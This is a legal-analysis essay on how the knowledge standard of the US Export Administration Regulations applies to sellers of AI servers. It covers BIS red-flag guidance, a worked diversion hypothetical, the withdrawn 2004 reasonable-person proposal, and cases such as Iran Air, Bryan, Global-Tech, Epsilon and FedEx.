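There is some support for treating the duty to inquire as binding. BIS put it in the Code of Federal Regulations, and in 2004 BIS wrote as though it already existed, remarking that the regulations did not limit any duty to inquire to the listed red flags. But section 764.2, which lists the violations, contains no separate offense of failing to investigate a red flag. BIS could try to use the general ban on conduct contrary to the EAR, but it would then have to explain how the guidance can add an obligation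 to the regulations despite the disclaimer that it does not change or interpret them. BIS proposed deleting that disclaimer in 2004, when it wanted to give the red flags a formal role in a new defense for exporters, but the proposal failed.

The guidance is best read as saying that a seller must inquire if it wants to avoid an inference of knowledge. Suppose a server maker ignores a red flag, but the machines end up in the university laboratory that the customer named, where no license is needed. The server maker has handled the sale badly but has not committed a violation. If the machines end up in Shenzhen instead, BIS can present the ignored red flag as evidence that the server maker consciously disregarded known facts.

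The disclaimer also weakens the guidance as a defense. If BIS was not interpreting the EAR when it described the duty to inquire, nor was it doing so when it announced the no-duty rule. A seller therefore can't treat the rule as formal protection. Still, BIS has told exporters in print that they don't have to investigate ordinary orders, so it would have some difficulty persuading a judge that an exporter should have investigated one.

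### An order for 96 servers

Suppose a company that registered four months ago wants to buy AI servers for resale. It is in a country where advanced chips can be shipped without a license, which excludes the five countries BIS added in November 2026. It orders 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100-class GPUs, or 768 GPUs in total. It buys the servers from a distributor, which buys them from the server maker, which buys the GPUs from the chipmaker. The reseller names a data center where the servers will run.

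At about 10 kilowatts (kW) per server, the order needs roughly 960 kW, but the data center has only 300 kW. That can run at most 30 servers, and fewer if the cooling shares the supply. The other 66 servers, with 528 GPUs, would have no power. Running all 96 at reduced power would not be a plausible explanation, because each would get about 3.1 kW, while eight H100s alone can draw 5.6 kW.

One red flag in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is a data center that does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling or space to operate the chips. The reseller's recent founding is a warning sign under the older red flag about buyers with little business background. The 2025 guidance also has a red flag for customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, but it adds little here because every company founded since then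 fits that description.

**The distributor** supplies the reseller and has the most information about who the reseller is, including its registration date, payment terms and delivery address. Even if the order form gives the data center's name but not its power supply, the distributor still has a huge order from a company with almost no history, which is enough to require it to ask who will use the servers and where.

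For new customers, BIS recommends that sellers obtain the customer's business license, the location of its ultimate parent's headquarters, and the name and address of the end user or next buyer. It also recommends a written attestation from the data center that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site has the necessary infrastructure. The seller can confirm this with a visit or an independent auditor. These steps are only recommended, but they are the obvious way to investigate a red flag. Asking for the attestation would probably expose the power shortage.

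The question about the parent company also matters because a Chinese parent would trigger the headquarters requirement, which BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The distributor's ignorance might not be a defense.

Whether the seller needs a license also depends on who will eventually use the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-center control of November 2026 applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the whole order comes to roughly 12.1 million. The seller would need a license if it knew that Chinese-headquartered companies would have access to nearly all of that computing power.

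Before installation, the server maker's engineers send the site a survey, and the response shows 300 kW of available power. They know how much the machines draw, so they can easily tell that this is too little. BIS's 2004 proposal explained that a seller's role affects what it should recognize as a red flag. A manufacturer should notice when a specification doesn't fit the stated use, while a freight forwarder might be better placed to notice that a stop on the route makes no sense. BIS also expected a manufacturer of specially ordered equipment to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. BIS never adopted this text, but it suits a test of awareness because an engineer understands more from the survey than a salesperson would.

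The server maker must ask where the other 66 machines will run and when that site will have power, but the survey must first reach someone who can stop the sale. If the engineers treat the shortage as a scheduling problem while the sales team processes the order, BIS can argue that the company knew about it all along.

The chipmaker sells GPUs to an established server maker, perhaps as part of a much larger order, and may see no red flag that would oblige it to ask where 768 of them are going. The server maker's knowledge does not automatically count as the chipmaker's, because the server maker is an independent customer, not an employee.

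But the chipmaker has the same red flags as the server maker if its own sales team reviews large orders to allocate scarce chips, and so receives the reseller's name and the site survey. It must then find out how the others have dealt with those red flags. It should ask to see the evidence rather than accept an assurance that somebody has checked, because BIS lets sellers rely on a customer's statements only until red flags call for verification.

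Several explanations could resolve the power shortage if the reseller can support them:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The data center is adding power | A signed contract with the utility or landlord, with a date, and deliveries timed to match |
| The other 66 servers are going to a second site | The address, the end user's name, and an attestation from that data center that it has at least 660 kW |
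| The 300 kW figure covers only one room | Confirmation from the data center's operator, not just from the reseller |
| The reseller is supplying several customers | Each customer's name, headquarters and installation site |

A seller that checks such evidence and finds it convincing has a strong defense to charges that depend on knowledge, even if the utility contract later turns out to be forged. A signed promise to obey the EAR would not resolve the flag, because it doesn't explain where the power will come from. Shipping only the 30 servers that the site can run would address the power shortage but would not resolve doubts about the reseller.

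Suppose the reseller answers that its end user is confidential, and the distributor and the server maker ship all 96 machines anyway. If both have seen the survey, they know the stated plan can't work for more than two-thirds of the order. That does not prove they knew the servers were going to China. The reseller might be stockpiling in the hope that prices will rise, or hiding a valuable customer from the distributor. BIS would have to show that the sellers were aware of a high probability of an unlawful destination or use, not merely that the paperwork was wrong. But a new company, a site that can't run the machines, a refusal to name the user and BIS's own published warnings about diversion together make a strong circumstantial case.

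Shipping without asking would not be much safer. BIS would lack the reseller's refusal as evidence, but it could argue that the sellers avoided asking because they expected a bad answer. If the survey arrives after the first 40 servers have left, it is not evidence of what the server maker knew when it shipped them. But the server maker should hold the remaining 56 until it has an explanation.

### If sales staff are told not to ask

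In a variation of this example with one fact changed, the distributor's sales director has told staff not to ask resellers about their end users and has removed the installation site field from the order form, so nobody at the distributor hears about the 300 kW data center.

The size of this order and the reseller's age are already suspicious, so the director's instruction forbids staff to do what BIS describes as their duty. The director could defend the instruction under the no-duty rule if the order had no red flags, because the law would not then require the questions it forbids. The instruction also leaves the delivery or installation address unknown, which BIS treats as another red flag for advanced chips. The distributor can expect that red flag on almost every large order because it deleted the address question from its form.

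The instruction differs a little from BIS's example of self-blinding, in which sales staff tell customers to keep quiet, because the distributor's staff could still listen if the reseller volunteered the information. But the distributor used to learn the installation site from the old form in the normal course of business, and the director stopped that.

Much would depend on why the director gave the instruction, as with any policy of not collecting customers' names, but also on when. A change made the week after another reseller's servers turned up in China would be very damaging. If BIS could prove a violation that does not require knowledge, such as an unlicensed sale to a Chinese-owned reseller, it could establish liability without the instruction, but would probably use it to seek a larger penalty.

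If the director only wanted to protect resellers' trade secrets, the distributor could have its compliance staff or an outside auditor collect the end users' names. It could then check orders without giving its salespeople a list of customers to poach.

The distributor's instruction does not protect the server maker either, because the server maker's engineers still have the site survey. If the server maker learns that the distributor no longer asks about end users, it also has good reason to stop relying on the distributor's assurances about them.

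## 2004 and 2005: the failed attempt to adopt a reasonable-person test

On October 13, 2004, BIS proposed defining knowledge to include what a reasonable person would have concluded, even if the seller had not. Exporters objected, and BIS withdrew the proposal two years later. The 1996 wording was still in force in 2026. The episode is useful today because BIS and the industry had to explain publicly what they thought that wording meant, and their explanations conflict.

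### The proposed definition

BIS wanted to make four main changes:

| Existing definition | Proposed definition |
|---|---|
| Awareness of a "high probability" | Awareness that something is "more likely than not" |
| No mention of a reasonable person | Also covers what a reasonable person in the party's situation would conclude is more likely than not |
| BIS infers awareness from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts | BIS infers it from these "inter alia" (among other things) |
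| The disregarded facts must be "known to a person" | Those words deleted |

The reasonable-person test would have mattered most. It would have settled the case of the new manager who accepts a suspicious $40 million server order but suspects nothing. Under the proposed definition, he would have had knowledge of a diversion if a reasonable reseller in his position would have thought it more likely than not.

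BIS presented the changes as clarifications. It said the reasonable-person test would help the public understand the definition, and "inter alia" would make clear that officials could rely on other evidence. Deleting "known to" would stop the definition from using the term it defined. The American Bar Association's Section of International Law accepted the last point but asked BIS to replace the words with a phrase such as "of which the person is actually aware". Otherwise, BIS could accuse a company of disregarding facts it had never known.

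BIS also said that the new definition would not apply to section 764.3(b), the EAR's criminal provision. But the text it published listed about a hundred provisions that the definition did or did not cover, and omitted that section. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members made up more than 85% of the US chip industry, noticed the omission and doubted that criminal charges based on the new definition would survive a constitutional challenge.

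BIS also proposed a smaller change, deleting the word "knowingly" from General Prohibition Five, under a heading about "superfluous or potentially confusing" uses of such terms. It said the substance would stay the same because the prohibition covers every requirement in part 744, not only those based on knowledge. The proposal weakens the defense of a seller that shipped AI chips in 2024 without realizing that its customer had a Chinese parent, when the license requirement for such customers was still in part 744. The seller could point to "knowingly", but BIS could answer that it had considered the word superfluous for twenty years. The seller's best reply is that BIS never removed the word, and courts usually try to give every word of a regulation some effect.

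### Eleven more red flags

BIS proposed to expand its list of red flags from 12 to 23. Some of the additions would suit AI hardware. One was a customer without appropriate facilities for the goods, which resembles the 2025 red flag for data centers without enough power. Others included equipment ordered for the wrong voltage, a delivery address in a free trade zone, different spellings of a customer's name on different shipments, and documents the seller suspects are false.

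Under the proposal, a seller would have had to treat any fact as a red flag if it would make a reasonable person in the seller's situation suspicious. The seller's inquiry would also have had to be reasonable for its situation, so BIS expected more of a manufacturer filling a special order than of an ordinary distributor. Depending on the circumstances, the inquiry would have included questioning the customer, searching the internet and other public information, and consulting official sources. The seller would have had to respond to red flags even after BIS had granted a license for the sale.

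The Bureau of Industry and Security received 18 letters on the proposal, and 11 of them objected to a red flag for customers known or suspected to have "dealings with embargoed countries". European and Canadian companies could lawfully trade with countries that only the United States had embargoed. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, warned that almost every significant foreign customer would raise this red flag, so investigators could find an ignored one in nearly any sale. A red flag triggers the duty to inquire, so if the coalition was right, sellers would have had to investigate almost all their significant foreign customers, rather than only those with suspicious facts about them.

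The bar association's section found a similar problem in the accompanying guidance. BIS had removed references to "the information that comes to your firm" and told exporters to "look out for" red flags, where the old text told them to decide whether there were any. The section asked whether an exporter would now have to read each new customer's entire website. BIS officials replied orally that they had not intended such a change. The proposal also kept the rule that a seller with no red flags has no duty to inquire. So BIS apparently did not mean to make sellers search for red flags, even while it was proposing a reasonable-person test.

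### A safe harbor that few exporters wanted

In return, BIS offered a safe harbor to sellers that reported a red flag and how they had resolved it. Suppose a server maker learned that a data center lacked the power to run the servers it had ordered, and then saw a signed contract for more power. To use the safe harbor, the maker would have had to obtain any license required for the item or destination and check the parties against government lists. Before shipping, it would also have had to send BIS a written report, by mail or overnight delivery, with all the material information about the red flag.

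BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree with the seller, say what further information it needed, tell the seller that the sale required a license, or take more time. The seller could not treat silence as agreement, but it could go ahead if it called after the expected date and learned that BIS would not respond. It could not apply for a license for the same sale while it waited. BIS's agreement would not protect a seller that had withheld relevant facts or was actually aware that a violation was more likely than not.

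Computer Associates, a software company, called the process a second tier of licensing. An exporter might wait 30 to 60 days for an ordinary license and then another 45 for the safe harbor. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, whose members included Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Intel, said many companies already had a simpler method, which was to apply for a license when in doubt and expect BIS to return the application if they didn't need one. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer added that a seller that asked BIS about a customer and received a warning would lose the business to competitors that had never asked. It wanted BIS to publish the customer's name.

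The Semiconductor Industry Association identified a more basic weakness in the safe harbor, which would have protected a seller from the reasonable-person test but not from a finding that it was actually aware of a probability just over 50%. The safe harbor would therefore have protected sellers mainly from a risk created by the same proposal.

Several computer companies wanted a different safe harbor, for high-volume goods of little strategic value. Sun Microsystems, which made servers and workstations, complained that the law in principle required the same screening for an uncontrolled cable as for advanced equipment. It suggested protecting sellers of low-level goods if they had checked their customers against government lists and had no actual knowledge or awareness of a violation. The Computer Coalition supported the idea but accepted that strategically controlled goods would need more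 extensive checks for red flags. Today's advanced AI chips would clearly count as strategically controlled, so the industry's 2004 argument for lighter screening is of little help to the companies that sell them.

### How high is a "high probability"?

BIS maintained that replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" was "not a change from current policy and practice". In its experience, companies already treated the two standards as the same. A company that saw signs of a forbidden use would apply for a license or give up the sale, and one that saw none would not need a license under either wording.

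David Kirby of the Texas company CustomsPoint liked most of the proposal but objected to this change. He wrote that most people without a law degree would take "more likely than not" to mean 51% or more, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80% to 100%. By his figures, a server maker that sees a 65% chance of diversion lacks knowledge under the existing definition but would have had it under the proposed one. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the new test "on the edge of flipping a coin". It described "high probability" as a small, manageable extension of actual knowledge that spared companies from weighing fine differences in likelihood.

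Other opponents looked for a legal equivalent of "high probability". The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer equated it with "clear and convincing evidence", a standard of proof that courts use for especially serious civil questions, such as whether to withhold life-prolonging treatment from a patient who can't decide. The coalition quoted a 2001 California decision that describes such evidence as leaving "no substantial doubt", and the bar association's section relied on the same decision. The Customs and International Trade Bar Association reported finding hundreds of federal cases that contrasted the two phrases.

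These cases are good evidence that lawyers don't ordinarily use the phrases interchangeably. But a standard of proof describes how sure a judge must be, while the EAR definition of knowledge concerns how likely the seller thought diversion was. In a civil case, BIS could prove knowledge even if the judge found it only slightly more likely than not that the seller was aware of an 85% chance of diversion.

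The comparison also sets the threshold too high. The EAR definition separately covers a circumstance that is "substantially certain to occur", so "high probability" must include something less certain. If it required the absence of any substantial doubt, the two parts of the definition would cover nearly the same cases. A 51% chance is still too low to be "high" in the ordinary sense of the word. Kirby's 80% is a reasonable guess at the lower limit, but nothing in the EAR requires that figure.

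BIS's argument from company practice is weaker. Boeing agreed that many exporters might already stop a sale when they thought a violation more likely than not, but said these exporters did so to protect themselves. It said they would lower their own threshold further if BIS lowered the legal one, to keep the same margin. The bar association's section expected some companies to stop at "any evidence" of diversion. Company practice therefore reflects a wish to avoid trouble rather than a view of what the law requires. BIS also overlooked the seller that investigates a suspicious fact, gets a partly convincing answer and is left with moderate doubt. For that seller, the choice between a 51% and an 80% threshold could decide whether the sale is lawful.

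Boeing was also concerned about servicing, which General Prohibition Ten covers. A lower threshold would have required Boeing to stop maintaining sooner an aircraft that might be carrying thousands of passengers. It thought even "high probability" was too low a threshold where flight safety was at stake.

*Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters* (2004) summarizes objections from the Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the federal Small Business Administration (SBA) that represents small firms. BIS had counted 149 companies that applied in 2003 for licenses triggered by knowledge, up to 106 of them small, and estimated that a training seminar would cost each at most $350. In its full letter, the office replied that the new wording could make small businesses liable where the old wording had not, exposing them to legal costs and fines. It asked BIS for a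 proper economic analysis.

### Negligence and corporate knowledge

The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer argued that the reasonable-person test would treat negligence as knowledge. Since negligence was not enough to establish knowledge under the anti-bribery law, the coalition concluded that the existing EAR test depended on what the particular seller knew or deliberately avoided learning. The argument is strong for the new manager with the $40 million order, whose only fault was failing to notice what others would have noticed.

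The bar association's section went further and predicted that the new test would differ little from strict liability in practice. That was an exaggeration. Unlike strict liability, the reasonable-person test would have given a defense to a careful seller deceived by a convincing forgery, because a reasonable person would have believed the forgery too.

The American Association of Exporters and Importers also overstated the protection in the existing wording. It told BIS that a person lacks knowledge if he actually believes the suspected fact does not exist. The anti-bribery law has that exception, but BIS left it out of the EAR.

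Sun questioned how BIS could apply knowledge, which it called an "anthropomorphic concept", to a large multinational. Such a company collects information about its customers in many places, some of it for marketing and unrelated to any particular sale. To act like one person who knew all this, the company would need systems that gathered the data from 90 or more countries, compared it and stopped suspicious orders in time.

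The problem Sun described is real, but it also exists under the current definition, because BIS must already decide whose awareness counts as the company's. A reasonable-person test might be easier to apply to a corporation, because a judge could ask what a well-run company would have noticed instead of looking for one person who was aware of everything. Sun thought the test could be a positive development in some situations, but it objected to the cost of connecting every piece of data for every cheap item it sold.

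Other parts of the proposal had some support as well. The customs bar welcomed a safe harbor and asked the government to combine its lists of restricted parties, as it now does. Computer Associates and the bar association's section found the longer list of red flags helpful for training employees, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to withdraw the rule except for the red-flag guidance. But none of the 18 letters defended BIS's claim that the two probability thresholds were the same.

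### The withdrawal and the present definition

BIS had reopened the comment period until December 15, 2004. On March 8, 2005, its officials discussed the proposal with an advisory committee of exporters and lawyers. Catherine Thornberry, an export consultant on the committee, complained that BIS had never really explained why it needed the changes. Roger Pincus, a Commerce Department lawyer, answered that BIS wanted to clarify the definition, though he acknowledged that many commenters did not think it had succeeded.

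Another member, Terence Murphy, asked about an email that traced the proposal to the National Security Council and the activities of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who supplied nuclear technology to other countries. William Arvin of BIS said he had received such an email within the past day and had not heard the story before. The email is weak evidence because its origin is unknown, but if the story were true, it would suggest that the government wanted a stricter rule rather than just a clearer one.

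BIS withdrew the whole proposal on October 18, 2006. In its notice, BIS cited the public comments and its review of "relevant provisions of the existing regulations". The mention of the comments suggests that the opposition had some effect. The reference to existing regulations may mean that BIS thought the proposal fitted badly with the rest of the EAR, or that the EAR already gave it what it needed.

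A defendant can't treat BIS's withdrawal of the proposal as an admission that the present definition excludes a reasonable-person test. BIS had described its changes as clarifications, and an agency can abandon a clarification without changing its mind about what the original means. The bar association's section attacked the proposal but described the existing inquiry as covering what a party "knew, should have known, or avoided knowing", which a prosecutor could quote in support of an objective reading.

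BIS's drafting of the proposal is better evidence for the defendant. BIS kept "reason to know" in the list of variants of "knowledge" but added a sentence stating that the definition incorporated an objective standard. If "reason to know" had already set one, that sentence would have been unnecessary, except perhaps for emphasis. BIS also distinguished "actual awareness" from knowledge based on the reasonable-person test when it set the limits of the safe harbor. Its officials plainly understood the difference, and the definition that remained in force spells out only actual awareness.

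Sellers have the better textual argument on the probability threshold, but relying on it is risky. BIS withdrew the words "more likely than not", but that did not retract its statement that they described existing practice. If a server maker wrote in an internal memo that there was a 65% chance its machines would go to China illegally, it could argue that 65% is not a "high probability", but it would be arguing this to BIS, which said in 2004 that anything over half was enough.

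## How courts have read knowledge and willful blindness, 1993 to 2022

BIS withdrew its proposal in 2006, leaving judges to work out what "knowledge" means in the EAR, and they have had few chances. Five decisions from 1993 to 2022 bear on the question, although none interprets section 772.1. They concern whether the government must prove knowledge at all, what makes a violation a crime, when avoiding a fact counts as knowing it, and how far "reason to know" extends in sanctions law.

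### Iran Air: a civil penalty without knowledge

In August 1985 Iran Air ordered three signal generators, which can test aircraft communications equipment, from the German affiliate of Fluke, an American manufacturer. Iran Air asked for delivery to Frankfurt airport "for reforwarding to Tehran Iran". The German company had none in stock, so it obtained them from the United States through a Dutch affiliate. Invoices between the Fluke companies carried a notice that the goods were licensed for Germany and that unlawful diversion was prohibited. The invoice to Iran Air had no such notice, and the airline shipped the generators to Iran without the required license.

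Five years later the Commerce Department charged Iran Air with causing an unlicensed reexport. An administrative law judge, who hears such cases for the department, dismissed the charge because the department had neither alleged nor proved a knowing violation. The acting under secretary overruled the judge, imposed the maximum fine of $100,000, and suspended the airline's export privileges for three months, or for two years if it didn't pay the fine promptly.

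In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered whether the export statute of the time allowed civil penalties without knowledge. The criminal provisions applied to people who acted "knowingly" or "willfully", but the civil provision did not mention a state of mind. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg found no clear answer in the text or its history, so she accepted the Commerce Department's reading that knowledge was not required. The reading was reasonable, and the Chevron doctrine then required courts to defer to reasonable agency readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in 2024 but said it was not calling into question earlier holdings that relied on it.

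The holding covers only rules that do not require knowledge. One part of the regulation in the case prohibited unlicensed reexports regardless of what the reexporter knew. The other prohibited exporting goods from the United States "with the knowledge" that someone would reexport them. If the department had charged the American manufacturer under the second part, it would have had to show that the manufacturer knew about the reexport. Judge Silberman wrote in a concurring opinion that the government had conceded it could not have penalized Iran Air at all without a regulation authorizing penalties for unknowing violations. Strict liability therefore depends on how the department words its rules, as well as on the statute.

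The German Fluke company had more warning than Iran Air, since it had both an order naming Tehran and an invoice prohibiting diversion. But the government's lawyer knew of no proceeding against any Fluke company. The D.C. Circuit mentioned this when it considered the penalty, along with the five-year delay and the administrative judge's view that the airline had made an inadvertent mistake. The court upheld the finding of a violation but told the under secretary to reconsider the sanction, because he had not explained why such a mistake deserved the maximum fine.

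### Bryan: what makes a violation willful

Prosecutors have a harder task because a criminal violation of the EAR must be willful. The usual meaning of that word comes from the Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan, who had no federal dealer's license, used other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, promised them he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. The evidence showed that he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement.

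Six of the nine justices upheld his conviction. They held that a defendant acts willfully only if he knows that his conduct is unlawful, though he need not know which law he is breaking. "Knowingly", by contrast, normally requires only knowledge of the facts.

Suppose a sales manager relabels AI servers as ordinary office computers and sends them to China through a shell company. Under the reasoning in *Bryan*, a prosecutor would not have to prove he had read the Commerce Control List, because the false labels are good evidence that he knew the shipment was illegal.

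A defendant might ask for the stricter test the Supreme Court had applied in some tax cases and in one about splitting up cash transactions to avoid a reporting rule, which required proof that the defendant knew of the specific legal duty. The Court explained that those laws were highly technical and could catch people engaged in apparently innocent conduct. Export classifications are at least as technical, and selling a server to a Japanese company looks much more innocent than selling a pistol with no serial number. But the justices refused to extend the exception to Bryan because the jury had already found that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The argument would probably fail for the same reason if a hardware seller had taken steps to hide a shipment.

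### Global-Tech: avoiding a fact on purpose

*Bryan* leaves open how to treat a seller who arranges not to learn the facts. The Supreme Court supplied a test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the product carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying the fryers to an American company.

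SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, but that willful blindness can satisfy this requirement. Under the test it took from the criminal cases, the defendant must personally believe it highly probable that the fact exists and must take "deliberate actions" to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence do not meet this test.

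The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices rejected that test but still ruled against Pentalpha, eight to one. They could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to claim ignorance later.

A Thomson Reuters commentary (2011) called the requirement of deliberate actions particularly important. That requirement is also the main difference from the EAR. Under section 772.1, awareness of a high probability is enough by itself, and avoidance is only evidence of that awareness.

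| The seller's state of mind | Willfully blind under *Global-Tech*? | Knowledge under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks diversion highly probable and refuses a customer list so as not to confirm it | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks diversion highly probable and ships without avoiding any information | No, though a jury might find actual knowledge | Yes |
| Sees a substantial risk that falls short of a high probability | No, at most reckless | No |
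| Suspects nothing, though a reasonable seller would | No, at most negligent | No, on the subjective reading |

The difference matters when a seller fails to ask. The Supreme Court criticized the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, which suggests that failing to ask is not enough. But one case it cited for its own test treated ignorance as deliberate when a defendant had notice that crime was "particularly likely" and intentionally failed to investigate. A seller accused of willful blindness could therefore dispute whether leaving a site survey unopened is an action to avoid knowledge. That dispute matters less under the EAR, because the unopened survey is only one piece of evidence about what the seller already suspected.

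Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, thought that willful blindness was not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He pointed out that a person can see a high probability that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. But he accepted that a jury may infer actual knowledge from a person's attempts to avoid confirming what he already believes. The EAR also treats avoidance as evidence, but BIS has to prove only awareness of a high probability, while Kennedy would have required actual knowledge.

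*Global-Tech* does not control the meaning of the EAR, which have their own definition of knowledge. But it helps a seller argue that "high probability" in that definition, a phrase that also comes from the Model Penal Code, refers to what the seller actually believed. The justices also named the D.C. Circuit, which decided *Iran Air*, as the one federal appeals court that may not have fully accepted willful blindness. That hesitation would matter less in an EAR case, because BIS wrote avoidance of facts into the definition and would not have to rely on a judge-made doctrine.

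### Epsilon: car stereos, Dubai and Iran

The case with facts closest to chip diversion is the D.C. Circuit's *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017), which concerned sanctions. Between 2008 and 2012, Epsilon, a California wholesaler of car audio and video equipment, made 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, concluded that Asra sold into Iran. The sanctions rules prohibited exports to anyone in a third country if the exporter had "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods were "intended specifically" for Iran. OFAC fined Epsilon $4,073,000.

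Much of OFAC's evidence came from Asra's public, English-language website. The contact page listed one address in Dubai and one in Tehran. Another page described ten years in Iran's car audio market and a network of 150 sales agents there. Every dealer on the site's long list was in Iran. The court said OFAC could reasonably infer from this that Asra's Dubai company distributed only in Iran. It added that Epsilon "had reason to know these facts" because they were on a public website.

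Epsilon had also seen the website and had copied pictures from it into a photo gallery labeled "Iran" on its own site. A freight manifest from 2008 recorded a shipment from Epsilon's address directly to Asra's Tehran affiliate. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a website the seller had never opened would be enough, although the court's wording suggests that it might be.

The standard of review also helped OFAC, because the judges asked only whether the agency had "more than a scintilla" of evidence, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion. OFAC had captured the website in December 2011, nine months after the last of the first 34 shipments. The court accepted the captures because nothing in the record suggested that the site had been different earlier.

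Epsilon objected that OFAC had not shown that any of the goods in these shipments reached Iran. The majority held that OFAC didn't have to, because the rule covered exports to a third country by someone with reason to know that the recipient planned to send the goods on to Iran, and did not mention arrival. Judge Griffith gave the example of someone who has mailed his brother a birthday card and would say that he has sent it, even if it has not arrived.

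Epsilon also relied on what it called an "inventory exception", under which a seller would not be liable for goods that went into a distributor's general stock. The court found no separate exception. A seller with reason to know that the distributor specifically intends to send the goods to Iran cannot avoid liability by passing them through a warehouse first. But the judges left open whether a seller would be liable if it knew only that a distributor deals "predominantly" with Iran. That question would matter to a server maker whose reseller has a few legitimate customers and many doubtful ones.

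The last five shipments, worth $35,629 in total, were different. Epsilon sent them to Asra after receiving a cautionary letter from OFAC in January 2012 about the 2008 shipment to Tehran. During the same period, an Asra manager wrote to Epsilon about a shop he was opening in Dubai. He complained about a local competitor, worried whether the products could withstand Dubai's heat, and mentioned customers from Africa and Central Asia. An Epsilon co-owner told him that the Dubai market was "all yours".

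These emails might have been a cover story, since Epsilon already knew that OFAC was investigating. Or Epsilon might have taken the warning seriously and continued only because it believed the new goods were for the shop. OFAC never said why it preferred the first explanation, and its penalty notice did not mention the emails. The court held that this failure made OFAC's finding on the five later shipments arbitrary, and sent that finding back to OFAC without deciding whether Epsilon was liable for them. It also sent back the whole fine, because OFAC had treated the five shipments as an aggravating factor for all 39 shipments.

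The case shows the value of keeping evidence of a customer's explanation and producing it in time. Epsilon had a distribution agreement in which Asra promised to sell only where American companies legally could, and letters in which Asra's manager denied any link with the Tehran company. Epsilon did not give OFAC these documents when it responded to the proposed penalty. The court refused to consider a letter that Epsilon produced only after OFAC had decided.

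Judge Silberman agreed with the majority about the last five shipments but would have sent all 39 back to OFAC. OFAC wrote in its decision that the goods "were sent to Iran", which could mean either that they had arrived or that somebody had dispatched them. In his view, OFAC had avoided the main legal question, and his colleagues had answered it for the agency. They relied on OFAC's earlier notice of its allegations, and he objected that courts review an agency's final decision, not its complaint. He also suggested that he might have rejected liability altogether if Epsilon had argued that OFAC could not interpret an ambiguous rule for the first time while imposing a penalty under it. His objections were about fair procedure, and he did not question whether a website could give a seller reason to know.

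### How far Epsilon applies to AI servers

Suppose a server maker sells to a distributor in Osaka whose public website lists dealers only in Chinese cities. If its marketing staff have copied photographs from that site, *Epsilon* is a good guide. The photographs would show that the staff had seen the site, so BIS could argue that the company consciously disregarded facts it knew.

The sanctions case, *Epsilon*, is a much weaker guide if nobody at the server maker has ever opened the website. OFAC's rule lists "reason to know" as an alternative to knowledge, whereas the EAR treat it as a variant of "knowledge" that, on the better reading, still requires awareness. Under its guidance, OFAC can also establish reason to know from general knowledge of an industry and the parties' course of dealing, among other things, while BIS tells sellers that they need not investigate a customer unless there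 is a red flag. The D.C. Circuit cited the EAR only for the meaning of "export" and did not discuss their definition of knowledge. A prosecutor could still cite *Epsilon* to support the objective reading, since it shows how judges read "reason to know" when no special definition applies.

If the order had a red flag, the server maker would find it harder to excuse not having looked at the distributor's website, since that is about the easiest inquiry it could make.

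The ruling on arrival is easier to apply here. General Prohibition Ten covers a sale made with knowledge that a violation "is about to occur" or "is intended to occur", so its wording does not require BIS to find the servers in a Chinese data center.

Part of the court's reasoning may help sellers. The court agreed with OFAC that goods are exported "to Iran" when the sender dispatches them with Iran as the intended destination. By that logic, if a Japanese buyer hides an order from Shenzhen, the deceived server maker has exported its machines to Japan, not China, and could argue this against a strict-liability charge based on where the machines ended up. BIS could reply that the EAR provision the court quoted treated goods "intended for reexport" to a country as exports to that country, without specifying whose intention counted.

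### FedEx: strict liability for helping

BIS may not need to prove what a seller knew if it can charge the seller with helping someone else's violation. Section 764.2(b) of the EAR forbids causing, aiding, abetting or permitting a prohibited act. In 2017 BIS accused the courier FedEx of doing so 53 times by carrying aircraft parts and other equipment without the required licenses. The recipients, both on the Entity List, were a French company that BIS had linked to Iran's military capability and a Pakistani nuclear institute. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the full name on the list, even if the address was the same or nearly the same.

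FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, having paid $370,000 in 2011 over six similar charges. It then sued, arguing that aiding and abetting requires knowledge and that the rules forced couriers either to verify the contents of packages or to stop serving companies such as Huawei. District Judge John Bates was unsympathetic, calling carriers "repeat players with the institutional knowledge and scale" to handle the EAR, as International Trade Insights' *D.C. Federal Judge Rules EAR Does Not Infringe FedEx's Rights* (2020) reported. Nvidia and the large server makers fit that description at least as well as FedEx, but a small reseller might not.

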